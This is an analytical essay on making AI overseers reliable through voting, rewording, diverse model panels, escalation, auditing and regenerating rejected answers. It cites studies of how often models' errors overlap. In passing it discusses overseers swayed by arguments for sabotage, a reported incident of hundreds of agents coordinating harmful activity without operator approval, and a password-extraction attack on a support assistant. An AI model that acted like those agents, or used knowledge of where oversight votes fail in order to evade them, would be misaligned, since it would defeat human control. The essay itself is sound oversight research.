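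Applying this to an amplification tree would mean letting copies work on overlapping parts of a problem, so that several reach the same subquestion from different directions. The overlap is easy to arrange in a puzzle because the moves come in a fixed order, but subquestions in a tree may not. Larger parts also give each copy more chances to make ordinary mistakes.

### Rewording the question

Starting a puzzle from an earlier position puts the same question in a different context. Rewording the question is a more general way to do this. If copies fail because of how the question happens to be phrased, giving each copy a different wording could make the failures random rather than shared by every copy.

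Suppose the copies are deterministic, so they always give the same answer to the same wording, and a share w of the reasonable wordings mislead them. If all copies receive the same randomly chosen wording, they succeed or fail together, and the group fails with probability w. If each copy receives a separate random wording, their errors are independent, and the usual voting formula applies with w as the error rate.

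| Share of wordings that mislead the copy | Nine copies, one shared wording | Nine copies, separate wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 40% | 27% |
| 60% | 60% | 73% |

Rewording therefore has the same threshold as any other vote between two answers. It helps if fewer than half of the wordings mislead the copy, even when the original wording does. If most wordings mislead it, using varied wordings makes the group more likely to fail. Rewording can also hurt on a question whose original wording was safe. If the copies always answered that wording correctly but 40% of the alternatives misled them, voting across nine separate wordings would raise the failure rate from zero to 27%.

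*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for language models in general. When there are many attempts, varying them helps a majority vote only if it makes the right answer the most common one, and it can lower accuracy if it makes a wrong answer overtake the right one. Variety is much more useful when something can recognise a right answer, because then one correct attempt is enough.

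When the cause of the failure is known, changing the format may work better than random paraphrasing. Pushkin and Abbé suggest, but did not test, giving every checker its own label or numbering the cells, so that the model no longer has to copy long rows of identical letters. This change is meant to lower every copy's error rate on the hard steps, whereas random rewording only makes the copies' errors differ.

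Christiano also proposed randomly varying the details of a query to defend against flawed intuitions. He expected this to remove problems specific to one formulation, but not cases where the underlying intuition is wrong. Rewording might therefore protect most copies from a phrase like "not playing solitaire", as long as whoever rewrites the query can read it safely. A persuasive argument for sabotage would probably survive, because a faithful rewording keeps the argument.

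## Do different overseers fail on different questions?

An argument for sabotage that persuades one overseer even after rewording might still fail to persuade a different overseer. A group could therefore consist of different people, independently written programs, or AI models from different companies. Voting would then correct mistakes that all copies of one overseer make, provided that the members do not usually fail on the same questions.

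### Measuring how far errors overlap

Two overseers will sometimes be wrong on the same question by chance. If their error rates are p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> and their errors are independent, this happens with probability p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>. The error correlation, φ, measures how far the real overlap exceeds that:

P(both wrong) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + φ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)).

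φ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the overseers are wrong on exactly the same questions. Two overseers with error rates of 1% and a φ of 0.39 are both wrong on 0.40% of questions, about 40 times as often as independent ones.

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, relates this overlap to the error rate of a majority vote of three. Let D be the probability that a pair is wrong together, averaged over the three pairs, and F the probability that all three members are wrong. The probabilities for the three pairs add up to 3D, but this sum counts a question three times instead of once when all three members get it wrong, so the majority is wrong with probability 3D − 2F. Since F can't exceed D, this lies between D and 3D. In the example, the vote fails on between 0.40% and 1.2% of questions, compared with 0.03% for independent overseers and 1% for one overseer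 alone.

For larger groups, a common summary is the effective number of votes, which Bay and Yearick calculated for repeated attempts at one question. With independent errors, the variance of the share of wrong votes is proportional to 1/n. When the average pair has an error correlation of φ, it is proportional to (1 + (n − 1)φ)/n instead, so the group is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent votes, with a ceiling of 1/φ.

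| Error correlation (φ) | 3 overseers | 9 overseers | 100 overseers | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

### The error rate of an unlimited vote

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how reliable a group with correlated errors can become. In their model, overseer j answers a true-or-false question with a hidden score

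Z<sub>j</sub> = √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξ<sub>j</sub>.

U describes how easy the question is and is the same for every overseer, while ξ<sub>j</sub> is specific to overseer j. Both follow the standard normal distribution. An overseer is wrong if its score falls below Φ<sup>−1</sup>(ε), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so each overseer has error rate ε. Any two overseers' scores have correlation r.

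In an unlimited group, the individual parts average out and only U matters. The majority is wrong whenever the question is so hard that each overseer is more likely to be wrong than right, which happens when √r × U is below Φ<sup>−1</sup>(ε). The error rate of the majority therefore approaches

Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(ε)/√r),

which is above zero whenever r is. Turkmen and colleagues proved that even the best possible way of combining the answers has this limit.

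| Error rate of each overseer | Unlimited vote, r = 0.3 | r = 0.55 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.085% | 0.71% |
| 10% | 0.96% | 4.2% | 8.8% |

The two higher values of r are realistic. Turkmen and colleagues tested 12 language models on true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions and found an average r of 0.55. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. When models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, the average was 0.90.

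With a 1% error rate and an r of 0.55, a vote among unlimited overseers is wrong on about one question in 1,170. In a tree of 1,111 nodes with such a vote at each node, there is a 61% chance that at least one vote goes wrong. At this error rate, an r of 0.55 produces a φ of only about 0.15, so even a modest correlation between the actual errors can make a large tree unreliable.

The lower limit comes from the assumed spread of difficulty, which always includes some questions that defeat most overseers. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee a lower limit. For example, two large groups can both have a 10% error rate per member and a φ of 1/3 but differ in how often their majority votes are wrong. In the first group, members err independently 40% of the time on a quarter of the questions and never on the rest, so the majority is almost always right. In the second, members all give the same answer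 on a third of the questions and err independently on the rest, with a 10% error rate on both sets. The majority is then wrong on 3.3% of questions. The effective number of votes can't exceed three in either group, so it can't replace a direct count of the questions that most members get wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Long before language models existed, software engineers tested whether different problem-solvers fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could consult any books but could not discuss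 the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at these rates. The difference is about 100 standard deviations. For example, a program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected under independence.

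The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of these values. Knight and Leveson didn't attribute the shared faults to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped them correct. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. The second explanation matters for overseers too, because the mistakes that survive training and testing may be the ones they are most likely to share.

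A shared misunderstanding doesn't always lead to failures on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that had it, but it caused more than one program to fail on only eight tests. No more than eight programs failed on any test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time.

As Knight and Leveson emphasised, the experiment therefore disproved independence for this problem but didn't show that voting was useless. Some proponents of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the software researcher Hatton later also found that independence failed, but showed that several versions could still be usefully more reliable than one.

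### Nine judges, two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Individual models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

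The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five models were already equivalent to 1.96 on average, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. To estimate what independent judges would achieve, Kohli sorted the pairs into three levels of difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. He then simulated judges that made each model's usual mistakes at each level, but independently of one another. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

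All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 99.98%. A program that stopped consulting judges once they all agreed would have accepted a wrong answer on about one in eleven of these pairs.

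Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items:

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single model | Predicted for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| The same task with other texts (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| More plausible of two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
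| Better of two replies (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the error correlation to 0.456. Mixing model families didn't help much either. Models from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than models from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

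Better weighting recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried one method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone and another that weights judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which also accounted for correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Weighting can reduce the influence of weak or redundant judges, but it can't recover the right answer when hardly any judge gave it.

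The 94% figure is probably too high a target. Three levels of human disagreement can't capture everything that makes a question hard for a language model, so some of the gap may reflect questions that are hard for all models. A vote goes wrong on such questions whatever makes them hard. Some of the models' errors are also debatable, because 36 of the 51 pairs that every model got wrong were in the third where humans disagreed most. But RewardBench items have definite right answers, and the nine models were worth only two votes there as well.

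### Do better models share more errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared many more models but used a slightly different measure, how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on a set of four-option questions, the average was 60%, while random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. For 349 models on questions with up to ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Wrong votes thus tend to concentrate on one answer, so plurality voting loses much of the advantage it has when they are spread out.

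Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for those similarities. This makes reliability amplification harder, because it needs members that are both accurate and different. Better models make fewer errors, so they aren't necessarily wrong together more often overall, but their remaining errors are harder to outvote.

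*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The vote still did much better than the average model, which was right on 74.6% of the questions. The value of a mixed panel therefore depends on whether its designer knows which member is best. In Colombian law, Gemini was clearly the best, and giving much weaker models equal votes only made the panel less accurate than Gemini alone. If nobody had known in advance that Gemini was best, the majority vote would have been a better choice than a model picked at random.

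### Choosing members that differ

Many measures of diversity mostly identify weak models, so they are of limited use to a designer who wants models whose errors overlap less. Kim's audit tested five such measures on 20 to 30 language models per benchmark. One of them, which Kim calls strict diversity, is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, so it counts shared errors as well as separate ones. Its rank correlation with the average error rate of three-model groups was between 0.97 and 0.99, so the most "diverse" group would nearly always have been the least accurate.

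Kim also checked every group of three. In every group, another member was right on at least one question that the best member got wrong. But a majority vote beat the best member in only 9.95% of groups on a general knowledge and reasoning test, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that required combining facts from several documents. The other two members outvoted the best member when it was right about three to four times as often as they corrected it when it was wrong. When Kim chose the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote beat it somewhat more often, in 16%, 13% and 3% of groups.

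How often members are wrong on the same question is a more useful guide, although Kim points out that this partly follows from the arithmetic of voting. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured these shared errors for pairs of overseers in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, as the share of false claims that both accept. They read each model's judgment with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

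The benefit was so small because the models accepted false claims often enough for much of the overlap to occur by chance, and lowering the correlation doesn't affect that part. Two overseers with a 1% error rate would both be wrong by chance on only 0.01% of questions. By the formula for φ, the same drop in correlation would reduce the questions that both get wrong from 0.37% to 0.27%. Diversity should therefore matter more for reliable overseers than it did in this experiment, although even 0.27% is 27 times the rate for independent overseers.

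The clearest evidence that careful selection can help comes from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026). Tieman and Markou wanted to compare how models produce their answers, not only what the answers mean, so they used a measure based on file compression. If two responses have a similar structure, a compression program can shorten them more together than separately. The researchers also shuffled the characters in each response to measure how much of the result came from its length and choice of characters alone, then removed that part.

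They calculated the measure for 38 models from responses to 100 open-ended prompts. From all 501,942 possible groups of five, they chose the 200 most diverse and compared them with other groups of similar accuracy on ten unrelated benchmarks. With a majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others, and slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. Differences in how strong the members were didn't explain the advantage, and the diverse groups were selected without using any questions with known answers.

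This is a reduction of about a tenth, whereas adding two independent copies of an overseer with a 1% error rate would reduce its failures more than thirtyfold. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups' answers were no more reliable than the other groups', and the diverse groups left more questions unanswered. Turkmen and colleagues found a gain of similar size by adding models one at a time according to how much new information their answers provided. Their best groups of five were wrong on 16.3% of the medical statements, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

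All these figures measure ordinary mistakes by models that are often wrong. They don't show whether models from different companies would become incorrigible on the same occasions. Tieman and Markou point to the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of the agents involved refused. The agents were working together, so the incident doesn't test separately sampled overseers, but it is a reason not to assume that only one copy will misbehave at a time.

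### Human judges

People may differ from one another more than language models do. Kohli sampled ten human answers for each item in the three sentence tasks and estimated that they were equivalent to 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes, about twice the figures for the nine models. The comparison favours people in one respect. The majority of the human annotators defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct, and a model that avoided it would count as wrong. Kohli also drew the answers from a pool instead of following individual annotators from one question to the next, so the estimate doesn't measure whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes.

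A 2020 experiment by Ought comes closer to an amplification tree with human overseers. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% confident was true, or at least 90% confident was false. The expert then supported the claim with several subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. Another expert chose quotations that counted against each step. The participants judging the argument saw only one step at a time, such as a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true.

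Ought's analysis covered 49 arguments with subclaims, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It included 207 steps, each rated by at least four people, with an average of 7.5 ratings per step. Ought combined the ratings for each step by taking a chosen percentile and comparing it with a threshold. For example, if four people answered 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile was 17.5%. Rejecting any one step of an argument was enough to reject the claim.

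Without evidence, participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With subclaims and quotations, the best setting classified 69% of the claims correctly, accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. This setting used the 1st percentile, practically the lowest rating, and a threshold of 23%, so a single very sceptical judge could reject a step. Ought chose these values after seeing the data, which makes the result look better than it would on new arguments. Accuracy was 59% with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%.

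Participants disagreed widely about the same step, but they also tended to err in the same direction. Most steps received an average rating above 50%, even steps whose claims the experts considered false. The researchers had expected that combining several ratings would smooth out occasional errors. Averaging does reduce the scatter, but it doesn't remove a shared bias, which explains why the lowest rating worked better than the mean.

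Ought then examined nine false claims that passed with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. In eight of them, judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was pleased to see it spread, but not that its politics were the reason. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history.

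Eight of the nine also contained steps that were too complex to judge easily. The format made such gaps harder to notice, because the expert arguing against a claim could only quote from the review and so could not point out flaws in someone else's reasoning. Additional judges would have read the same incomplete evidence. Ought instead proposed changing what judges saw, by letting the opposing expert explain the flaw and breaking the argument into simpler steps, but had not yet tested either change.

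## How can disagreement be detected and used when many answers are acceptable?

Ought's judges all rated the same claims, so the researchers could combine their ratings. A program has much less to compare when each copy writes its own answer to an open question. If three copies draft a reply to an angry customer, the drafts will almost certainly differ, and the differences alone don't show whether any of them is bad.

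### Ninety-nine good answers and one bad one

Christiano uses an extreme example to show that reliability amplification is sometimes impossible. In it, a question has 100 possible answers, 99 good and one bad, and each copy picks one at random, so each has a 1% error rate. He argues that if the copies with good answers cannot agree with one another at all, there may be no way to reduce the group's error rate below 1%.

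Counting votes doesn't make the bad answer less likely to win, because all 100 answers have the same chance of receiving any given number of votes. Each answer, including the bad one, therefore wins 1% of the time. Three copies give three different answers 97% of the time, and the program then has to choose at random. A thousand copies would give each answer about ten votes, and the bad answer would still win 1% of the time.

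Voting can make an overseer less reliable if the copies that err agree on an answer and the others don't. Suppose each copy gives the same bad answer 2% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among 99 good answers, so that each good answer has a probability of just under 1%. The bad answer is then the most common one, and a plurality vote among enough copies will almost always choose it, even though each copy is right 98% of the time.

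The good copies can avoid this problem if they have a way to agree on one answer. For example, if they can all recognise the good answers and always choose the first alphabetically, the question in effect has a single right answer, and a majority of three fails only about 0.03% of the time.

### Correct programs that disagree

Software engineers ran into a similar problem on questions that seemed to have one right answer. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that correct programs can produce completely different outputs when their decisions depend on comparing rounded numbers. Independently written programs usually calculate slightly different values for the same quantity, so near a threshold, one program's value may fall above it and another's below.

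The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* explains how two comparisons with thresholds can leave a vote among three programs without a majority, even when no program has a fault. Suppose an aircraft switches to landing mode below 100 metres. Two programs calculate a height of 99.9999 metres and enter landing mode, while the third calculates 100.0001 metres and does not. The first two then compare the aircraft's speed with another threshold, and a similarly small difference puts them on opposite sides of it. All three programs now give different commands. Each command may be acceptable, but the vote has no majority, a problem that a single program would not have had.

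Treating nearly equal numbers as equal doesn't help. With a tolerance of one metre, the same disagreement can arise at 101 metres instead of 100. Rounding fails similarly, because two close numbers can lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Brilliant and colleagues proved that a rule each program applies on its own can always give close numbers the same result only if it gives every number the same result. Such a rule would have to treat 1 like 2, 2 like 3, and so on, until it treated all numbers alike.

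The programs could avoid the problem by exchanging their intermediate values and agreeing on them before each comparison, but this is impractical according to the textbook chapter. In an amplification tree, voting on subquestions has much the same effect, because every copy one level up receives the same winning subanswer.

How long a disagreement lasts depends on what the programs store. Programs without memory, and programs that keep reassessing the flight mode, will agree again once their inputs move away from the threshold. But if one program marks a sensor as failed and ignores it from then on, while the others keep using it, they may never agree again. For such systems, the chapter's only practical suggestion is to switch to a backup or a fail-safe mode. Copies of an overseer that have each formed a private plan may also never agree again.

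### Approving, splitting and grouping answers

One remedy is to judge each answer instead of checking whether the answers match. In a software design called a recovery block, a program runs one version of the code, applies an acceptance test to its output, and tries another version if the test fails. As *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) points out, this allows different correct outputs, whereas N-version voting requires a single correct output. Christiano's approval vote uses the copies themselves as the acceptance test, so it assumes that a copy can recognise good work it would not have produced itself.

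Another remedy is to split the open question into yes-or-no questions. For a proposed reply to a customer, the copies could vote on whether it promises a refund, whether company policy allows one, and whether the reply reveals private information. If three copies vote on each of ten such questions, and each copy independently errs 1% of the time, all ten majority votes are right 99.7% of the time. The reply could still be bad in a way that the questions don't cover.

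Agreement on a yes-or-no question is also weaker evidence than agreement on a question with many possible answers. In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) derived the probability that an answer is right from the number of programs that agree on it. Suppose three programs are each right 60% of the time and exactly two of them agree. On a yes-or-no question, the answer they share is still only 60% likely to be right. With ten possible answers, and wrong votes spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, it is 89% likely to be right.

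Majority votes on separate parts of a decision may also contradict the majority vote on its conclusion. Suppose the rule is to lock an account if the login is suspicious and the account gives access to sensitive data. One copy thinks both conditions hold, another thinks only the first does, and a third thinks only the second does. A majority accepts each condition, yet only one copy in three would lock the account. The designer has to decide in advance whether to count votes on the conditions or on the conclusion.

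A program can also group answers by meaning and count the answers in each group. "Lock the account and phone the employee" and "Call the employee after disabling the login" would then count as two votes for the same proposal. The program can, for example, convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers whose embeddings are similar enough. This helps when the good answers differ only in wording. But if one good copy proposes locking the account and another proposes forcing a password change, their votes remain separate.

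The proof about close numbers suggests why no similarity cut-off is entirely safe. A series of small changes can turn any answer into a very different one, so a cut-off must either separate some answers that are nearly the same or merge some that are not. A cut-off that is too strict splits the votes for a good answer, while one that is too loose may group "turn logging on" with "turn logging off", and the program may then return the wrong answer.

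Whatever groups the answers is a single point of failure, like the program that counts the votes. If it makes a serious mistake in one vote out of 1,000, a tree of 1,111 nodes has a 67% chance of containing at least one such mistake, however many copies vote. Several programs could vote on whether two answers mean the same thing, but programs that rely on the same embeddings would share many of their mistakes.

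In the worst case, a shared component makes disagreement impossible. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on satellite catalogue data that used the same set of constants. The set gave some status codes the wrong meaning, and because both checks relied on it, they could never disagree about a code. A second look at the data, prompted only by a feeling that the results were thin, revealed the errors. The three checks that found them all used the catalogue's own descriptions of its data, such as its page of definitions, instead of comparing two calculations.

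### Drawing more answers or abstaining

Disagreement is a useful warning when answers can be compared. Three copies with independent error rates of 1% disagree on about 3% of yes-or-no questions and are all wrong on one in a million. But when many answers are acceptable, disagreement means little unless the copies or a grouping program can filter out harmless differences. In the example with 99 good answers, the copies would disagree 99.99% of the time.

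The simplest response to disagreement is to draw more answers, as the early-stopping rules do. This settles most chance disagreements with only a few extra consultations, but mistakes that most copies share go undetected.

Members of a group can also abstain. To deal with inconsistent comparisons, Brilliant and colleagues proposed that each program raise a flag when a value is suspiciously close to a threshold. The voter then ignores that program's output. If two out of three programs raise the flag, the remaining program decides alone, and the others cannot outvote it if it is wrong. A program with an ordinary fault may not raise the flag.

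Abstaining makes a system less available. The aviation software guidance DO-178B, in a passage quoted by the US National Academies, warns that monitoring for disagreement between different programs raises the probability of losing the function they perform. Both real errors and brief differences that exceed the monitor's limits can trigger it. If every node in a 111-node amplification tree abstained unless three copies agreed, at least one node would abstain in 96% of runs, even if each copy were right 99% of the time. Abstention at a node is therefore practical only if something else can answer the question.

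Requiring a majority is a mild form of abstention, since the vote fails if no answer gets more than half. In an example from McAllister and colleagues, five programs choose among four answers, and each program is right between 36% and 82% of the time. A strict majority gives the right answer 73.5% of the time. Accepting the most common answer, with ties broken at random, raises this to 85.1%, but the system then accepts a wrong answer as right the other 14.9% of the time.

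### Escalating to a better overseer

Instead of abstaining, the group can pass the question to a slower or more expensive overseer, but it then has to decide which votes justify doing so. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) compares several policies for making this choice in a mathematical model, without running any language models.

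In the model, nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question. In 90% of cases, each worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In the other 10%, something they share, such as a false source document, misleads them, and each is wrong either 80% or 90% of the time. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict.

Checking the closest votes reduces errors more than random checking when shared failures make each worker wrong 80% of the time, but less when they make each worker wrong 90% of the time. At 80%, sending all 5–4 and 6–3 votes to the verifier, about 26% of cases, reduces the error rate from 11.6% to 7.9%, while checking the same number of cases at random reduces it only to 9.1%. At 90%, checking the close votes gives an error rate of 10.0%, compared with 9.4% for random checks.

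The formulas in the paper explain the reversal. They give the following probabilities that the majority is wrong, before any check:

| Vote | Workers wrong 80% of the time in shared failures | Workers wrong 90% of the time in shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26% | 21% |
| 6–3 | 11% | 4% |
| 7–2 | 10% | 6% |
| 8–1 | 10% | 12% |
| 9–0 | 10% | 24% |

With the stronger shared failures, a unanimous verdict is wrong more often than a 5–4 verdict. All nine workers are right in only 13% of ordinary cases, but all nine are wrong in 39% of shared failures, so a unanimous vote may be a sign of a shared failure. Ranking the checks by how much error each is likely to remove sends unanimous votes to the verifier first and reduces the error rate to 6.7%.

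This ranking requires good estimates of the error rates, which a designer can get only from questions with known answers. It also requires the exact vote counts. If three groups of three workers each report only a majority verdict, the node above can't distinguish a narrow result from a unanimous one.

Failures that mislead both the workers and the verifier go undetected. If the verifier is always wrong during shared failures of the weaker kind, checking every case leaves an error rate of 11.8%, slightly worse than no checks. The best policy Krishnamaneni and Kurni evaluated for that situation checks only the 5–4 votes and has an error rate of 10.4%. Escalation in a large tree also requires many consultations with the better overseer, about 290,000 if 26% of the votes in a six-level tree were checked.

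### Examining where the reasoning diverges

An overseer can sometimes resolve a disagreement by looking only at the step where two arguments part ways. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor that does this for language models:

1. A program divides each model's reasoning into short steps.
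2. It merges steps with similar embeddings, so the lines of reasoning form a tree that branches wherever they differ.
3. At each branching point, another model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch.
4. The auditor chooses the branch with the best evidence and moves on to the next branching point.

The auditor can also keep several branches open for a while, in case its early choice was wrong. Language models tend to favour the more popular branch, so Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches in which the more popular branch was not reliably the right one.

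They tested the system on mathematics and general reasoning questions, using models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. Across four existing ways of organising the models, it was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote. The gain was smaller with a stronger model, at 0.4 to 0.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The improvement came from questions on which a minority had the right answer. A majority vote gets all of these wrong by definition. On GSM8K, the auditor recovered the right answer in 65% of them, while a model that judged the complete lines of reasoning did so in 7%. On harder competition problems, the figures were 82% and 73%. The auditor also used fewer tokens, about 970 per question compared with 1,760 for the other model. Solving the problem again took about 2,050 tokens and usually worked worse.

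In GSM8K, the auditor overruled the majority on 2.7% of the questions where the majority was right. At these rates, auditing does more harm than good unless the majority is wrong, and a minority right, on at least about one in 25 of the questions. When three copies with independent error rates of 1% split two to one, the majority is wrong only one time in a hundred. An auditor for a reliable overseer would therefore have to make far fewer mistakes than this one, or examine only votes with some other sign of trouble.

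Auditing can't help if all the copies follow the same wrong reasoning, because the tree then has no branch to examine. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, along with cases where no copy found the right solution. The merging step could also hide a real disagreement, because two steps that differ in a single digit may have very similar embeddings. If the program merges them, the difference never reaches the auditor.

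### Rejecting and regenerating answers

A group can also discard a doubtful answer and ask for a new one. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, call their version Repeated Checking with Regeneration. One model proposes an answer, and n checkers independently approve or reject it. If fewer than k approve, the model writes a new answer and the process repeats. Because good answers don't have to match, the method can be used even when thousands of answers are acceptable.

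Suppose a share b of the proposed answers are bad. Let P<sub>b</sub> be the probability that a bad answer gets enough approvals and P<sub>g</sub> the same probability for a good one. Among accepted answers, the share of bad ones is

F = bP<sub>b</sub> / (bP<sub>b</sub> + (1 − b)P<sub>g</sub>).

If a check costs c times as much as writing an answer, the average cost of an accepted answer, measured in answers written, is

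(1 + nc) / (bP<sub>b</sub> + (1 − b)P<sub>g</sub>).

The denominator is the probability that any one proposal passes, so stricter checking costs more partly because the model has to write more answers.

Watts and Sokol tested the method with six checkers on two deliberately difficult tasks. In one, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. In the other, GPT-3.5 Turbo acted as a customer service assistant and faced an attempt to extract a secret password. They continued each test until the checkers had accepted 1,000 answers.

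| | Mathematics problem | Secret password |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without checking | 62% | 22% |
| Chance that a checker approves a good answer | 73% | 95% |
| Chance that a checker approves a bad answer | 21% | 18% |
| Answers written to get 1,000 accepted | 2,405 | 1,137 |
| Failures among accepted answers | 15.6% | 3.2% |

An accepted answer to the mathematics problem cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its predictions and results fit its own formula only if the threshold was three. By that formula, a threshold of four would have reduced failures on the mathematics problem to about 4%.

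In the password task, the checkers rejected 136 unsafe replies and one safe reply, but accepted 32 unsafe ones. The simple formula predicted a failure rate of 2.2%, below the actual 3.2%, because it gives every bad answer the same chance of approval, although more convincing ones are more likely to pass. A version of the formula that uses a separate approval rate for each sampled answer predicted 4.2%.

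Watts and Sokol estimate that with that more cautious version, reducing failures tenfold adds about 10 to 13 times the cost of one unchecked answer. By extrapolation, a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer in the mathematics task and 160 times in the password task. They prove that failures keep falling exponentially as spending rises if the answer with the highest approval rate is safe, but note that nobody can guarantee this condition when the number of possible answers is enormous. A sample of 50 or 100 answers would probably miss a bad answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts.

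Strict checking can backfire when every checker approves such a bad answer. Suppose each checker approves a good answer 90% of the time. If ten checkers must all approve, 0.3% of accepted answers are bad. If fifty must all approve, hardly any good answers pass, and the bad share rises to 16%. The model would also have to write more than 160 answers for each one accepted. Each new attempt is another chance for a convincing bad answer to appear, and the checkers' unanimous approval gives no sign that it is bad.

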